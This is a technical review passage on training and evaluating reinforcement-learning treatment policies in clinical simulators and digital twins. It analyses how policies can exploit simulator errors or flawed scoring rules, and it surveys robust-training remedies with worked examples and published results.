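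Their first theorem concerns a family of models that can't reproduce reality exactly, for example because their equations are misspecified. For the member of the family with the lowest prediction error, there is always some reward under which it ranks some set of policies in the wrong order. Since the model is imperfect, it must get the probability of some outcome wrong for some state and treatment. For example, the treatment might really lead to recovery 70% of the time while the model predicts 50%. If recovery earns 1 point and non-recovery earns 0, the model will wrongly rank the treatment below an alternative that earns 0.6 points for certain.

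A second theorem shows that if another model in the family is more accurate at that point, some decision problem exists that this model gets right and the model that is most accurate on average gets wrong. So lower average error does not guarantee better decisions.

These theorems show only that a bad case exists, and the proof builds the reward specifically to expose the error. They don't show that a clinically sensible reward would lead to a wrong ranking. The argument also applies to any imperfect model, including one trained by Amad and van der Schaar's own method. The practical question is whether the model is right about the policies and outcomes under consideration.

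### A cubic example

Their clearest example has one state variable, $x$, and an action $a$ between −1.5 and 1.5. Higher $x$ is better. In reality, apart from some random noise,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a - a^3$$

The twin has to use a straight line, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \beta a$, so its equation is misspecified. The training data contain actions spread evenly over the whole range. The slope that minimises the squared prediction error is

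$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^4]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]} = 1 - \frac{1.0125}{0.75} = -0.35$$

The slope is negative because the cubic term dominates for large actions. Now suppose the choice is between three policies, each of which always takes a single action, either −0.58, 0 or +0.58. The linear term dominates for these small actions.

| Action | True change in $x$ per step | Change predicted by the most accurate line |
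|---|---|---|
| −0.58 | −0.385 | +0.203 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.58 | +0.385 | −0.203 |

The line with the lowest prediction error ranks the policies in the reverse of their true order. Decision-targeted training gives the line a positive slope instead. The resulting line predicts less accurately over the full range of actions but orders the three available ones correctly.

Amad and van der Schaar built two more small examples. In one, the model has too little capacity to represent both a variable that swings widely but doesn't affect the reward and a steadier one that does. Conventional training used much of that capacity on the first variable and identified the better of two policies in only 20% of runs. In the other, a large hidden influence obscures the small effect of the action, and conventional training was right 65% of the time. Decision-targeted training was right every time in both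 examples. However, it had only two policies to rank, and the researchers gave it their true values, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

### Training a twin to rank policies

The method starts from Kendall's rank correlation, which goes through every pair of policies and checks whether two rankings agree on which one is better. This measure can't guide training directly. Small changes to the model usually leave the ranking as it was, so they give no hint of which direction would improve it. Amad and van der Schaar therefore replace the yes-or-no check with a smooth function:

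$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\right)\tanh\!\left(\frac{\hat\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the target difference in value between policies $i$ and $j$, and $\hat\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference in the twin. The function tanh ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to those limits for large differences. The constant $\alpha$ sets how large a difference must be to count fully.

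Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and policy A should beat policy B by 2 points but loses by 1 in the twin. The product is 0.96 × (−0.76) = −0.73, which raises the loss and pushes the twin toward ranking A above B. If A should beat B by only 0.1 points, the first factor is 0.1 and the pair has little influence. This is sensible because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal treatments does little harm.

The full training objective combines this with the usual prediction error:

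$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

In the main experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.1. Keeping the prediction term matters because clinicians may want to inspect the simulated patient courses, and a twin trained only to rank policies could produce implausible ones.

The true values are unknown outside the small examples, so the target differences come from fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from recorded data. The twin simulates only the first 20 steps of each policy to reduce computation, and the same estimates provide the value of the later steps.

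The researchers first tried this on six standard control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a simulated robot walk. The regret from choosing the policy that scored highest in the twin fell from 4.08 to 1.88, averaged over five types of neural network. Prediction error rose by 17%.

### The cancer experiment

They then turned to the simulator of chemotherapy with radiotherapy from the DTR-Bench benchmark, in its hardest setting, with noisy measurements and half of the observations missing. The twin had to rank five treatment plans:

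- no treatment
- 2 Gy of radiation on five days a week
- continuous low-dose chemotherapy
- an adaptive plan that combines both treatments while the tumour is large
- an aggressive combination every day

The researchers also tested the twins on 11 policies not used in training. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one no better than chance.

| | Conventional twin | Decision-targeted twin |
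|---|---|---|
| Regret, five training plans | 59.56 | 26.96 |
| Rank correlation, five training plans | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Prediction error | 0.329 | 0.334 |
| Regret, 11 new policies | 95.88 | 49.27 |
| Rank correlation, 11 new policies | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The conventional twin ranked the five plans barely better than chance. The decision-targeted twin cut the regret by more than half, with only 2% higher prediction error. Someone comparing the twins by prediction error would therefore have slightly preferred the conventional one.

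The result for the five plans comes from five training runs, and the second twin's regret has a standard error of 11, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. For the new policies, regret also fell by about half, but the standard error is about 18 for each twin, and the difference is less than twice its own standard error. The evidence that the benefit extends to new policies is therefore suggestive at best.

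The accuracy of the target rankings depends on the off-policy estimates behind them. Amad and van der Schaar acknowledge that these estimates can be biased when the data hardly cover a policy, and that the twin may copy the bias. Their experiment mostly avoided this problem because they collected the data by running each of the five candidate plans for 1,000 steps. A hospital has no such data for a treatment plan that nobody has used. Its records may also be confounded, and training would then push the twin toward a confounded ranking.

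In the control tasks, the estimates alone ranked the policies nearly as well as the twin and sometimes better. A hospital that wanted only a ranking might not need a twin. But a twin lets clinicians look at simulated courses of treatment and reject any that make no medical sense.

In the cancer experiment, a simulator stood in for real patients, and the twin learned to imitate that simulator's equations. Nobody knows whether the five plans would rank in the same order in real patients, so the experiment provides no evidence about which cancer treatment is best. It is still good evidence that prediction error can be a poor guide to decision quality.

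Ranking a fixed list of policies is also easier than training a new one. RL searches through a huge number of policies, including many that no one would have listed. In the cubic example, the decision-targeted line has a positive slope, so a search over all actions from −1.5 to 1.5 would choose +1.5. In reality that action lowers $x$ by 1.875 per step, the worst result in that range. The conventional line, which ranked all three policies backwards, would lead the search to −1.5, which happens to be the best action.

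## How a policy comes to exploit the simulator's errors

In the clearance example, the policy would have chosen 500 mg whether the patient's true clearance was 4 or 6, so the simulator's error could make the treatment too weak as easily as too strong. Model exploitation is more one-sided because training tries many treatments and keeps the ones that score well. A treatment can score well because it is good for the patient or because the simulator overestimates its benefit, and the two cases can't be told apart from the score. A policy selected through a long search therefore usually has a simulated value that is too high, which there is no particular reason to expect of a policy chosen in advance.

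### Picking the winner from noisy estimates

This happens even when the simulator is right on average. Suppose ten regimens each keep patients free of progression for 12 months, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 months. Whoever picks the regimen with the highest estimate is really picking the largest of ten errors. For $n$ independent errors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, measured in standard deviations, the largest is on average

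$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_1,\dots,z_n)\big] \approx \begin{cases} 1.54 & n = 10\\ 2.51 & n = 100 \end{cases}$$

The winner of the ten therefore appears to give about 15.1 months, and the winner of a hundred about 17, an overestimate that statisticians call the winner's curse.

Patients lose nothing in this example because the ten regimens are equally good, but the winner does worse than the simulator predicted. If the regimens' true values vary as much as the errors do, the search helps patients. The winner of ten then appears to be 4.4 months better than the average regimen and is actually 2.2 months better.

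The problem arises when the simulator predicts the effects of some regimens much less accurately than others. Suppose nine familiar regimens each give patients 12 months, and the simulator's typical error for them is half a month. A rarely used regimen gives 9 months, with a typical error of 4 months. The rare regimen will have the highest predicted benefit about 18% of the time. When it does, the simulator typically predicts about 15 months, but the patient gets 9. The "silver bullets" in the GYMIC sepsis simulator were errors of this type, since they involved treatments that few recorded patients had received.

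A real simulator's errors are correlated across similar regimens, because the same equations predict their outcomes. This correlation can reduce the problem, since overrating every regimen equally doesn't change which one ranks highest. But the shared equations can also make the error grow steadily as the dose moves away from the data, which can steer the search toward those doses.

### A straight line through a toxicity curve

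Let $x$ be the dose as a multiple of the standard dose. The benefit is $6x$ and the true harm is $2x^3$, so harm rises slowly at first and then steeply. The net benefit, $6x - 2x^3$, is highest at $x = 1$, where it equals 4.

The modeller has data only for doses between 0.5 and 1, and describes harm by a straight line, the tangent to the true curve at 0.75:

$$\text{predicted harm} = 3.375x - 1.6875$$

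Between 0.5 and 1, this line is never wrong by more than 0.31. With noisy toxicity data, it could easily pass for a good fit. But the predicted net benefit is now

$$6x - (3.375x - 1.6875) = 2.625x + 1.6875$$

which increases with every increase in dose. The program therefore picks the largest dose it may give.

| Dose | Predicted net benefit | True net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.79 | 3.78 |
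| 1.0 | 4.31 | 4.00 |
| 1.2 | 4.84 | 3.74 |
| 1.5 | 5.63 | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 6.94 | −4.00 |

If a clinician had fixed the dose at 0.8 beforehand, the simulator would have estimated that policy's value almost exactly. But when the maximum dose is 2, it overestimates the value of the policy that training finds by nearly 11 points. Someone watching training would see only the middle column, in which the policy keeps improving.

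The tangent lies below the true curve at every dose except the one where they touch, but a line without this one-sided error also predicts that net benefit rises with dose. A least-squares line through evenly spread doses from 0.5 to 1 is too high in the middle of that range and too low at both ends, with errors of at most 0.2. It predicts a net benefit of 6.75 at a dose of 2. More data from the same range would only make the estimate of this line more precise.

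A better equation does help. A quadratic that also matches the curvature of the true harm at 0.75 puts the best dose at 1.04, a loss to the patient of about 0.01. Capping the dose at 1.2 also helps, because the policy based on the tangent then loses only 0.26 compared with the best dose.

### When to expect exploitation

The general argument has four premises: the simulator has errors that the policy can reach, some of them make a treatment look better than it is, the policy search finds those errors, and nothing in training penalises the policy for exploiting them. If all four hold, some exploitation is very likely, although it may do little harm. Each premise can fail in a clinical simulator.

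Dose limits can keep the policy away from the simulator's worst errors. Most clinical simulators have them. The givinostat policy, for example, could change the dose by only one 25 mg step at a time. Dose limits are probably the best practical protection of the four, but they can make treatment worse. In the toxicity example, a cap of 0.8 would keep the policy where the simulator is accurate, but it would leave the patient 0.22 worse off, nearly as much as the cap of 1.2 would. If a treatment better than current practice requires doses outside the recorded range, a strict limit rules it out. Limiting each dose also doesn't limit the patient's state, because a long run of permitted doses can exhaust the bone marrow in a way that no recorded patient experienced.

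A policy can exploit errors in a pharmacological model even when the model's equations are smooth. A large neural network may make absurd predictions for a few odd combinations of inputs, and a search may find them. A PK-PD model with a dozen parameters has fewer such combinations. But a straight line is perfectly smooth, and it led the policy to the worst dose available. Amad and van der Schaar note that their theorem about wrong rankings can apply directly to equation-based twins. Smoothness does make exploitation easier to spot, since the policy tends to end up at the edge of the permitted range, where a pharmacologist would probably question it. Errors can also make a treatment look worse than it is. A model that overestimates toxicity at high doses leads to undertreatment, which harms patients without inflating the policy's score.

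Limiting the choice of treatments leaves the search fewer simulator errors to exploit, but cutting a hundred regimens to ten lowers the overestimate of the winner's value only from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.5. The number of possible schedules also grows quickly with the number of decisions. The prostate cancer policy has only two options a month, but 65 monthly decisions allow about 37 billion billion schedules before any safety rule excludes some of them.

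*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyzes this question mathematically, calling a simulator exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the reverse of their true order. If policies can freely adjust the probability of choosing each treatment, a simulator avoids being exploitable only if it ranks every pair correctly or rates all policies as equal. When the reward is wrong instead of the simulator, an imperfect but harmless substitute reward exists for nearly any finite list of policies. The paper shows by counterexample that the same conditions do not guarantee a harmless imperfect simulator.

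A simulator can be exploitable in this sense even if training never reaches the reversed pair of policies, or loses little by choosing the worse one. A particular short list of policies may also contain no reversed pair. The paper uses Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma to derive a "safe horizon", a length of treatment within which large reversals are impossible. With a 1% error per transition and at most one point per decision, their limit implies that over six decisions the simulator can't reverse the ranking of two policies whose true values differ by more than about 0.3 points. Over 65 decisions, it could reverse a difference of up to 34 points.

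The remaining objection is that feedback stops an error from making the policy look better than it is for long. If a patient responds badly, the policy sees the blood count and lowers the dose. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which describes a planning method for general control tasks, has some evidence for this objection. In a task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright, the predicted and actual returns differed little over ten test episodes in each of three runs. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon was probably the reason, and that replanning at every step may also have compensated for errors in the model.

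However, a pendulum responds almost at once, while toxicity from chemotherapy can take weeks to appear. Feedback also helps little during training, because it comes from a simulated patient whose equations are wrong. In the toxicity example, a simulated patient on twice the standard dose has only moderate toxicity, so the policy learns to continue that dose. Some training methods penalise uncertain predictions directly, but ordinary RL does not.

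### Exploitation outside medicine

Computer scientists have known about the problem for decades. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites work by Jakobi and colleagues from 1995, when roboticists were already finding that behaviour that succeeded in simulation could fail on a real robot. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned simulators, calls exploitation the central vulnerability of RL that trains on a learned model and credits Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and Janner and colleagues (2019) with describing it.

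Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs, then trained a policy inside the imitation. The policy found a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing at all, but this didn't work in the real game. This is a clear case of exploitation, and it was easy to demonstrate because the researchers could run the policy in the real game as often as they liked.

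### A score that ignored tumour growth

Xie and colleagues found a closely related problem in their prostate cancer simulator. Their safety rule requires treatment in the first month and whenever PSA is at or above its pre-treatment level. At every other visit, the policy may withhold the drug. Their main definition of progression counts tumour growth whether or not the patient is on the drug. The alternative definition, from earlier work, counts growth only if the patient took the drug in the preceding month.

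The table shows the average number of months before progression in the same 1,000 virtual patients. Xie and colleagues trained a separate set of policies under each definition.

| | Growth always counts | Growth counts only during treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 |
| Pause-and-resume rule from the pilot trial | 29.58 | 52.60 |
| Withhold the drug whenever allowed | not reported | 53.79 |
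| RL policies | 50.35 | 53.79 |

The trained policies do no better than the withholding rule under the second definition because growth during a break never counts against them. When PSA returns to its starting level, the safety rule forces a month of treatment, the tumour usually shrinks, and the next break can begin, so the policy gains nothing from treating earlier.

Adaptive therapy relies on breaks from the drug, so withholding it can be reasonable. But patients treated this way may spend years with a tumour close to its original size, and sometimes well above it, without any reduction in the score. Xie and colleagues concluded that the second definition can't be used to judge whether adapting treatment to PSA is worthwhile. The definition came from work on a different hormone treatment, with a different tumour model, and may be more informative there.

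The tumour equations are identical in both columns, so the policies exploited the scoring rule rather than an error in the predicted tumour. This is usually called reward hacking, though the distinction hardly matters for the patient. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any ranking reversal caused by a wrong simulator could also arise from a wrong reward in the true environment, but the converse does not always hold.

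Someone who looked only at the scores would have preferred the flawed definition, because under it RL gains three more months and even the old pause-and-resume rule looks excellent. Xie and colleagues noticed the flaw because they included a deliberately crude rule in the comparison. Adding such a rule seems an easy test to run in any simulator.

### A planner that recommended more steroids

*EHR-MPC*, the sepsis planner that works with a learned digital twin, is a less certain case. Its twin is a neural network similar to an early language model, trained on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients from eight hospitals. The twin learned to predict the next token in a patient's record, where each token stands for an event such as a heart rate in a certain range or a dose of hydrocortisone.

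To simulate a treatment, the software inserts the drug's token into the patient's record, and the twin generates the next 24 hours. A second, smaller network then estimates the patient's risk of death from the twin's internal state. Once a day, the planner compares four options, built from vasopressors, antibiotics, steroids and no drug, and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Because it searches the twin's predictions for the most favourable one, it can exploit errors in the same way as a trained policy, even though it doesn't train one in advance.

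The researchers tested how the twin responds to drugs by inserting the same token up to 20 times, as if the patient had received a higher dose. They did this for severely ill patients, with a SOFA score of at least 6. The table shows some of their results for predicted risk of death.

| Number of tokens | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
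| Vasopressors | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Antibiotics | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

In the steroid response, the predicted risk moved up and down between 0.33 and 0.41 for up to ten tokens before falling, though the paper describes the response as a consistent, monotonic decrease. When the planner was set to reduce deaths, it recommended steroids more often than clinicians had given them.

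The researchers think this favours the planner. A 2025 Cochrane review of randomized trials found that steroids probably reduce deaths from sepsis. The RL policies that the researchers trained for comparison recommended fewer steroids than clinicians gave, as did the policy in an earlier RL study. On this reading, the twin learned a real benefit of steroids that the other methods missed.

The twin may also be wrong, and the planner may have exploited the error. A drop in the risk of death from 38% to 12% would be enormous for any sepsis drug, far beyond what a "probably" in a review of trials suggests. Twenty steroid entries in a row must be rare in the records, so the twin had little basis for its prediction. A repeated entry also isn't the same as a larger dose.

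Confounding could also contribute. It usually makes a drug look harmful, as may have happened with vasopressors, but here it could make steroids look helpful. A long run of steroid entries can mark a patient who lived long enough to receive them all, or who took steroids for a different illness. Only 11% of the patients had a sepsis diagnosis. Liu and colleagues write, "Conditioning on an observed treatment is not the same as simulating an intervention." *EHR-MPC* acknowledges that confounding may make the twin unreliable for treatments that are rare in the data.

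Steroids had the lowest predicted risk of the three drug classes at every number of tokens tested, so a planner that compares classes by predicted risk will tend to recommend steroids, whether or not the difference is real. The sharp drop in the steroid curve probably didn't drive the recommendations directly, because the planner considers at most five representative drug tokens per class, according to the paper's appendix, and the curve is roughly flat in that range. The published figures don't include the predicted risk without any drug, which would be the most useful comparison.

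Agreement with trials is weak support for the planner's recommendations. The trials measured the average effect of steroids, and doctors still disagree about which patients should receive them, when, and at what dose. A planner that recommended more steroids for the wrong reasons would agree with the trials just as well.

### Planning on one checkpoint and scoring on another

In the researchers' main simulations, the planner chose treatments with the same twin that then scored them, so it could have been exploiting the twin's errors. To test this, they had the planner use a version of the twin saved 40% of the way through training, while a later version simulated the patients and scored the results. The planner still beat the clinicians' policy and did only modestly worse than before, though its performance fell more when the goal was to reduce deaths than when it was to lower SOFA. The researchers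 conclude that this robustness "rules out the concern" that the planner merely exploits a shared model.

That conclusion goes too far. The test can expose errors in the early version that are gone from the later one, but it can miss errors they share. Both versions come from the same training run, with the same patients, network design and tokens. If steroids look too effective in the records because of who received them, both versions can learn that pattern, and more training may strengthen it.

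Suppose that, in the example of the ten equally good regimens, the two versions share 90% of their error variance. The winner then looks 1.54 standard deviations too good in the version used to select it and 1.38 too good in the version used to score it. Its apparent advantage shrinks by only 10%, although its true advantage is zero. We should also expect a modest drop if the planner really is good, so the test does little to distinguish a good planner from shared error.

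In the paper's twin, the planner consistently outperformed the RL policies. But when the researchers estimated each policy's value from the recorded outcomes of real patients, the planner and the RL policies came out about equal, with overlapping confidence intervals. Such estimates are noisy and may hide a real difference. Still, a planner that uses the twin before every decision has an obvious advantage when it is also scored in the twin, and that advantage may not carry over to patients. It's unclear from this evidence whether the planner exploited the twin's errors, and the steroid recommendations shouldn't count as support for either side until someone tests them on data that those errors can't affect.

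### How much evidence there is from clinical simulators

Another recent study resembles the toxicity example in that the treatment looks best at its maximum. Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, used the records of 1,181 people who took herbal medicine to keep a chronic bowel disease in remission. They fitted a model to 4,141 intervals between visits to predict how much remission status would improve by the next visit under reduced, standard or intensified treatment. They then used the model to score several policies.

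Always intensifying treatment scored highest, at 0.864. The clinicians' actual decisions scored 0.063, about the same as random choices (0.061). Either the clinicians' adjustments achieved almost nothing or the model lacks information that they used. The researchers warn that confounding by indication affects the link between stronger treatment and improvement. Patients whose treatment is intensified during a bad spell have the most room to improve, and many would have improved anyway, which may partly explain why intensification scored so high.

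The researchers didn't recommend the highest-scoring policy. They subtracted a penalty for the burden of treatment, with a larger penalty when the disease is quiet. The resulting policy scored 0.552 and still recommended intensified treatment at 47% of visits in the third of patients with the least gut inflammation, and at 89% in the third with the most. The penalty is clinically sensible, since one of the herbs needs safety monitoring. But its size is adjustable, so the policy recommends intensified treatment less often because of the researchers' judgement, not because of anything the model learned about harm. Intensified treatment may really work better, and nobody has shown that the model is wrong, so this is at most a suspected case of a policy exploiting model error.

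Very few clinical cases since 2025 are documented even this well. In the prostate cancer study, the policies exploited a scoring rule, and the researchers noticed before drawing conclusions from the results. In the sepsis and colitis studies, exploitation is plausible but unproven. None of the three studies shows a policy that exploited an identified error in the simulated physiology and then did worse in real patients.

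This scarcity is not very reassuring, because most clinical policies are never tested outside the simulator or the records it was built from, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber could catch the problem by running their policy in the real game. A study that scores a policy only in the simulator it was trained in will report a high value whether the policy is excellent or merely exploits the simulator's errors.

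## Training policies that withstand model error

Ordinary RL treats the simulator as if it were the patient, so nothing in training discourages a policy from relying on the simulator's errors. Researchers can change this by training on many different virtual patients, penalising treatments with uncertain effects, restricting the policy's choices, or correcting the patient model during treatment. All of these can make treatment worse if the simulator was already accurate. Xie and colleagues measured both this harm and the protection against model error in one prostate cancer simulator, which makes their study unusually informative.

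### The prostate cancer model

The simulated tumour contains $S$ drug-sensitive cells and $R$ resistant ones. With time in days, and with $d = 1$ in months on abiraterone and $d = 0$ in months off it, the model is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 0.0208\,S\left(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa\,(1-0.95\,d)}\right), \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = 0.0121\,R\left(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells that the available space and nutrients can support. The drug cuts this capacity by 95% for sensitive cells, so most of them die. It has no direct effect on resistant cells, whose growth only competition limits. The parameter $\alpha$ is the strength of that competition, and the fit to 32 patients gave $\alpha = 6$. At this value, resistant cells stop growing once sensitive cells fill about a sixth of the capacity. If $\alpha$ were 2, sensitive cells would have to fill about half. The success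 of adaptive therapy therefore depends heavily on $\alpha$.

Xie and colleagues call the pilot trial's pause-and-resume rule AT50, after the 50% drop in PSA that triggers a pause. Their own policy is a neural network with a memory. Every month it receives the latest PSA reading and a summary of past treatment, so it can adjust to the patient's response. Average time to progression is 50.35 months under this policy, compared with 29.58 under AT50 and 15.81 under continuous treatment.

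The policy uses about as much drug as AT50 (30% of months compared with 29%) but gives it in twice as many courses. It leaves 0.2% of patients more than three months worse off than continuous treatment would, compared with 28.4% for AT50. This is probably because AT50 waits to restart treatment until PSA is back at its starting level. Sensitive cells with room to grow can increase up to 1.8-fold in a month, so some tumours pass the 20% limit for progression before the next visit.

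### Training on varied patients

The simplest protection is to vary the virtual patients during training, which roboticists call domain randomisation. The program looks for the policy with the best average value over a distribution $p$ of patient parameters $\theta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\big[J(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

The earlier clearance example shows the trade-off in making a policy robust to model error. When patients' clearances varied, giving everyone 500 mg led to an average toxicity risk of 32% instead of the expected 12%. Lowering the dose to about 432 mg brings the risk back to 12%, but patients who clear the drug quickly then get an exposure of only 72, when the target is 100. The engineering study *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a wider range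 of simulators covers larger errors but makes learning harder and can make the policy more conservative.

A policy with memory can avoid part of this loss by starting cautiously and adjusting to the patient's response. Xie and colleagues tested this by training policies on a broad population built without the 32 fitted patients. In this population, competition strength ranged from 2 to 8, the growth factor varied by up to 25% in either direction, and between 0.1% and 50% of the starting tumour was resistant. On the 32 fitted patients, the resulting policy averaged 48.59 months, compared with 48.43 for a policy trained on a population modelled on those patients. Training on the broader population did not lower the average here, but the fitted values of competition and growth both lay within its ranges.

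*Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning* reports a narrower check that varied the patients only after training. The study trained two policies on one nominal patient, whose tumour had 21 cell types ranging from fully sensitive to fully resistant. It then tested them on 100 virtual patients whose growth rates and drug sensitivities differed from the nominal values by up to 10%. The policy that could choose any dose shrank the nominal tumour by 89.1% and the varied tumours by an average of 84.1%. The policy limited to seven dose levels shrank them by 86.9% and 82.8%, respectively.

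The tumour remaining at the end was 46% larger under the first policy and 31% larger under the second, a bigger difference than these drops suggest. A 10% range is modest for biology. In the earlier example of a fitted population, 95% of patients had a clearance between about half and almost double the typical value. The policies also received exact counts of all 21 cell types, which no clinic can measure.

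Training on varied patients can't prepare a policy for patients outside the chosen distribution. Because it maximises an average, it can also produce a policy that treats a small group inside the distribution badly. If 2% of virtual patients are unusually sensitive to the drug, their outcomes make up only 2% of the score.

### Training with noisy measurements

In Xie and colleagues' tests, random errors put each PSA reading anywhere from 82% to 122% of the true value. These errors cut the ordinary policy's average from 50.35 months to 32.96 and raised the share of patients it harmed from 0.2% to 14.4%. A policy trained with the same noise averaged 44.49 months under these errors and harmed 2.0% of patients. With perfect readings it averaged 45.94 months, 4.41 fewer than the ordinary policy. That loss seems clearly worth accepting, because real PSA readings always vary by roughly as much as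 those in the tests.

Time to progression fell even more under AT50, to 16.46 months, barely better than under continuous treatment. Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, found much less harm from noise. For one patient in their related two-population model, noisy PSA was about as likely to lengthen the time to progression under AT50 as to shorten it. The two studies probably differ because Browning and colleagues count tumour growth as progression only during treatment, so their score does not penalise restarting treatment late.

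Xie and colleagues train their policy with noise that is independent from month to month, which makes it fairly easy to filter out. Averaging three such readings reduces the typical error by 42%. Errors can persist in Browning and colleagues' model, which was fitted to real PSA records. In their simulation of one patient, PSA is about 20% too low for several months while the tumour stays the same size. Averaging hardly reduces an error like that, and a policy trained on independent noise may mistake it for a real response to treatment.

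### Training against an adversary

Robust optimisation prepares a policy for bad cases instead of average ones. Xie and colleagues set it up as a game between the policy $\pi$ and a second program $\sigma$, the adversary, which alters the tumour's parameters to make the policy fail:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma}\; J(\pi,\sigma)$$

Thirty-two pairs of values for competition and growth were drawn before training. Competition strength could range from about 2 to 18, and growth could be about 22% slower or 28% faster than in the fitted model. Each month, with probability $\rho$, the adversary picks the pair that governs the tumour until the next visit. Otherwise the program draws one of the 32 at random. The adversary gets four rounds of learning for each one the policy gets.

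The table gives the average number of months before progression across 1,000 virtual patients. The robust policy was trained with $\rho = 0.5$. In the last column, each policy or rule faces an adversary trained against it with $\rho = 1$.

| | Fitted model | Noisy PSA | Parameters vary at random | Strongest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 | 16.11 | 12.72 |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 16.46 | 19.04 | 11.65 |
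| Ordinary policy | 50.35 | 32.96 | 45.74 | 17.46 |
| Noise-trained policy | 45.94 | 44.49 | 47.15 | 18.80 |
| Robust policy | 48.45 | 36.92 | 53.07 | 25.08 |

When the fitted model is right, the robust policy does 1.90 months worse than the ordinary one. This loss ranged from 1.58 to 2.22 months across the three values of $\rho$ used in training. Under the strongest shift, the robust policy does 7.62 months better. If the only possibilities were a correct model and the strongest shift, robust training would be worthwhile whenever the chance of the shift was above about 20%.

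The third column is perhaps more informative, because it involves no adversary. The random parameters make the disease slightly easier to control on average, since they tend to strengthen competition. The robust policy improved under these conditions, but the ordinary policy got worse because training had fitted it closely to one pair of parameters.

When Xie and colleagues drew 32 new pairs from the same distribution, the robust policy's advantage under the strongest shift fell from 7.62 months to 2.69 (20.13 months against 17.44 for the ordinary policy). Part of the earlier gain evidently came from tailoring the policy to the original 32 pairs. The protection against harm held up better. With the new pairs, 0.1% of patients did more than three months worse under the robust policy than under continuous treatment, compared with 20.4% under the ordinary policy.

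Training on a varied patient population did not protect the policy as well as training with an adversary. Under the strongest shift, a policy trained on the broad population without an adversary fell to 13.64 months on the 32 fitted patients, while a robust policy trained on the same population with an adversary still achieved 21.18 months.

Each method also worked best against the problem used in its training. The noise-trained policy did little better than the ordinary one under the strongest shift, and the robust policy lost about 11 months when readings were noisy. Xie and colleagues suggest combining the two methods when PSA errors are a concern, but they report no policy trained both ways. The adversary is a trained program that may miss the worst sequence of parameters, so the true worst case could be lower than the last column's figures.

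### When the equations are wrong

All of these tests use the same two equations. The adversary can change the parameters every month, which produces tumour curves that no fixed parameters could, so robust training may protect against some misspecification by accident. But the adversary can't add a third cell type or make PSA drift away from tumour size. Nobody has tested how the robust policy performs if the equations have the wrong form.

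Failures to fit patient data are a good reason to want such a test. Browning and colleagues fitted their model to records of men on intermittent hormone treatment, a different therapy for the same disease. They could not fit it to 12 of the 85 patients with enough data, which they attribute to misspecification.

They also built an example in which the wrong equation fits well. In the "true" tumour, the drug halves the growth rate of resistant cells, while in the fitted model resistant cells grow at the same rate on and off treatment. The fitted model reproduced the PSA data from adaptive therapy, but its predictions for continuous treatment and for a fixed schedule of 100 days on and 100 days off were unreliable. The fitted growth rate is roughly an average of the two true rates:

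$$\bar r \approx \varphi\, r_{\text{on}} + (1-\varphi)\, r_{\text{off}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the share of time on treatment. It therefore suits only schedules with a similar share.

Suppose abiraterone halved the growth rate of resistant cells during treatment, and a modeller fitted the single-rate model to patients on AT50. Those patients were on the drug 54% of the time in the pilot trial, so the fitted rate would be 0.73 times the off-treatment rate. The correct average would be 0.85 times the off-treatment rate under a policy that treats in 30% of months, and 0.5 times under continuous treatment. The model would therefore underestimate resistant growth under the new policy and overestimate it under continuous treatment, and both errors would make the new policy look better than it should in a comparison of the two. Varying the parameters around 0.73 would not reveal the problem, because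 the true rate changes with treatment.

Robust training also assumes that the reward is right. Adaptive therapy deliberately keeps a larger tumour in the body, which may give the cancer more opportunity to spread. Browning and colleagues simulated this for one patient, assuming that the risk of metastasis rises with the tumour's surface area. The adaptive schedule AT50 always delayed progression, but it delayed metastasis in only about 27% of simulations. This result depends on an assumed rate of spread that would be hard to measure in a real patient. Even so, a policy that reliably delays progression despite model error can still be worse for the patient.

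### Penalising uncertain predictions

Another approach leaves the simulated patients alone and changes the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates how uncertain the simulator's prediction is for dose $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers usually train several models on the same data and use their disagreement as $u$. MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) popularized this form of penalty. MOReL, from the same year, instead ends the simulated course with a large negative reward once the models disagree by more than a set amount.

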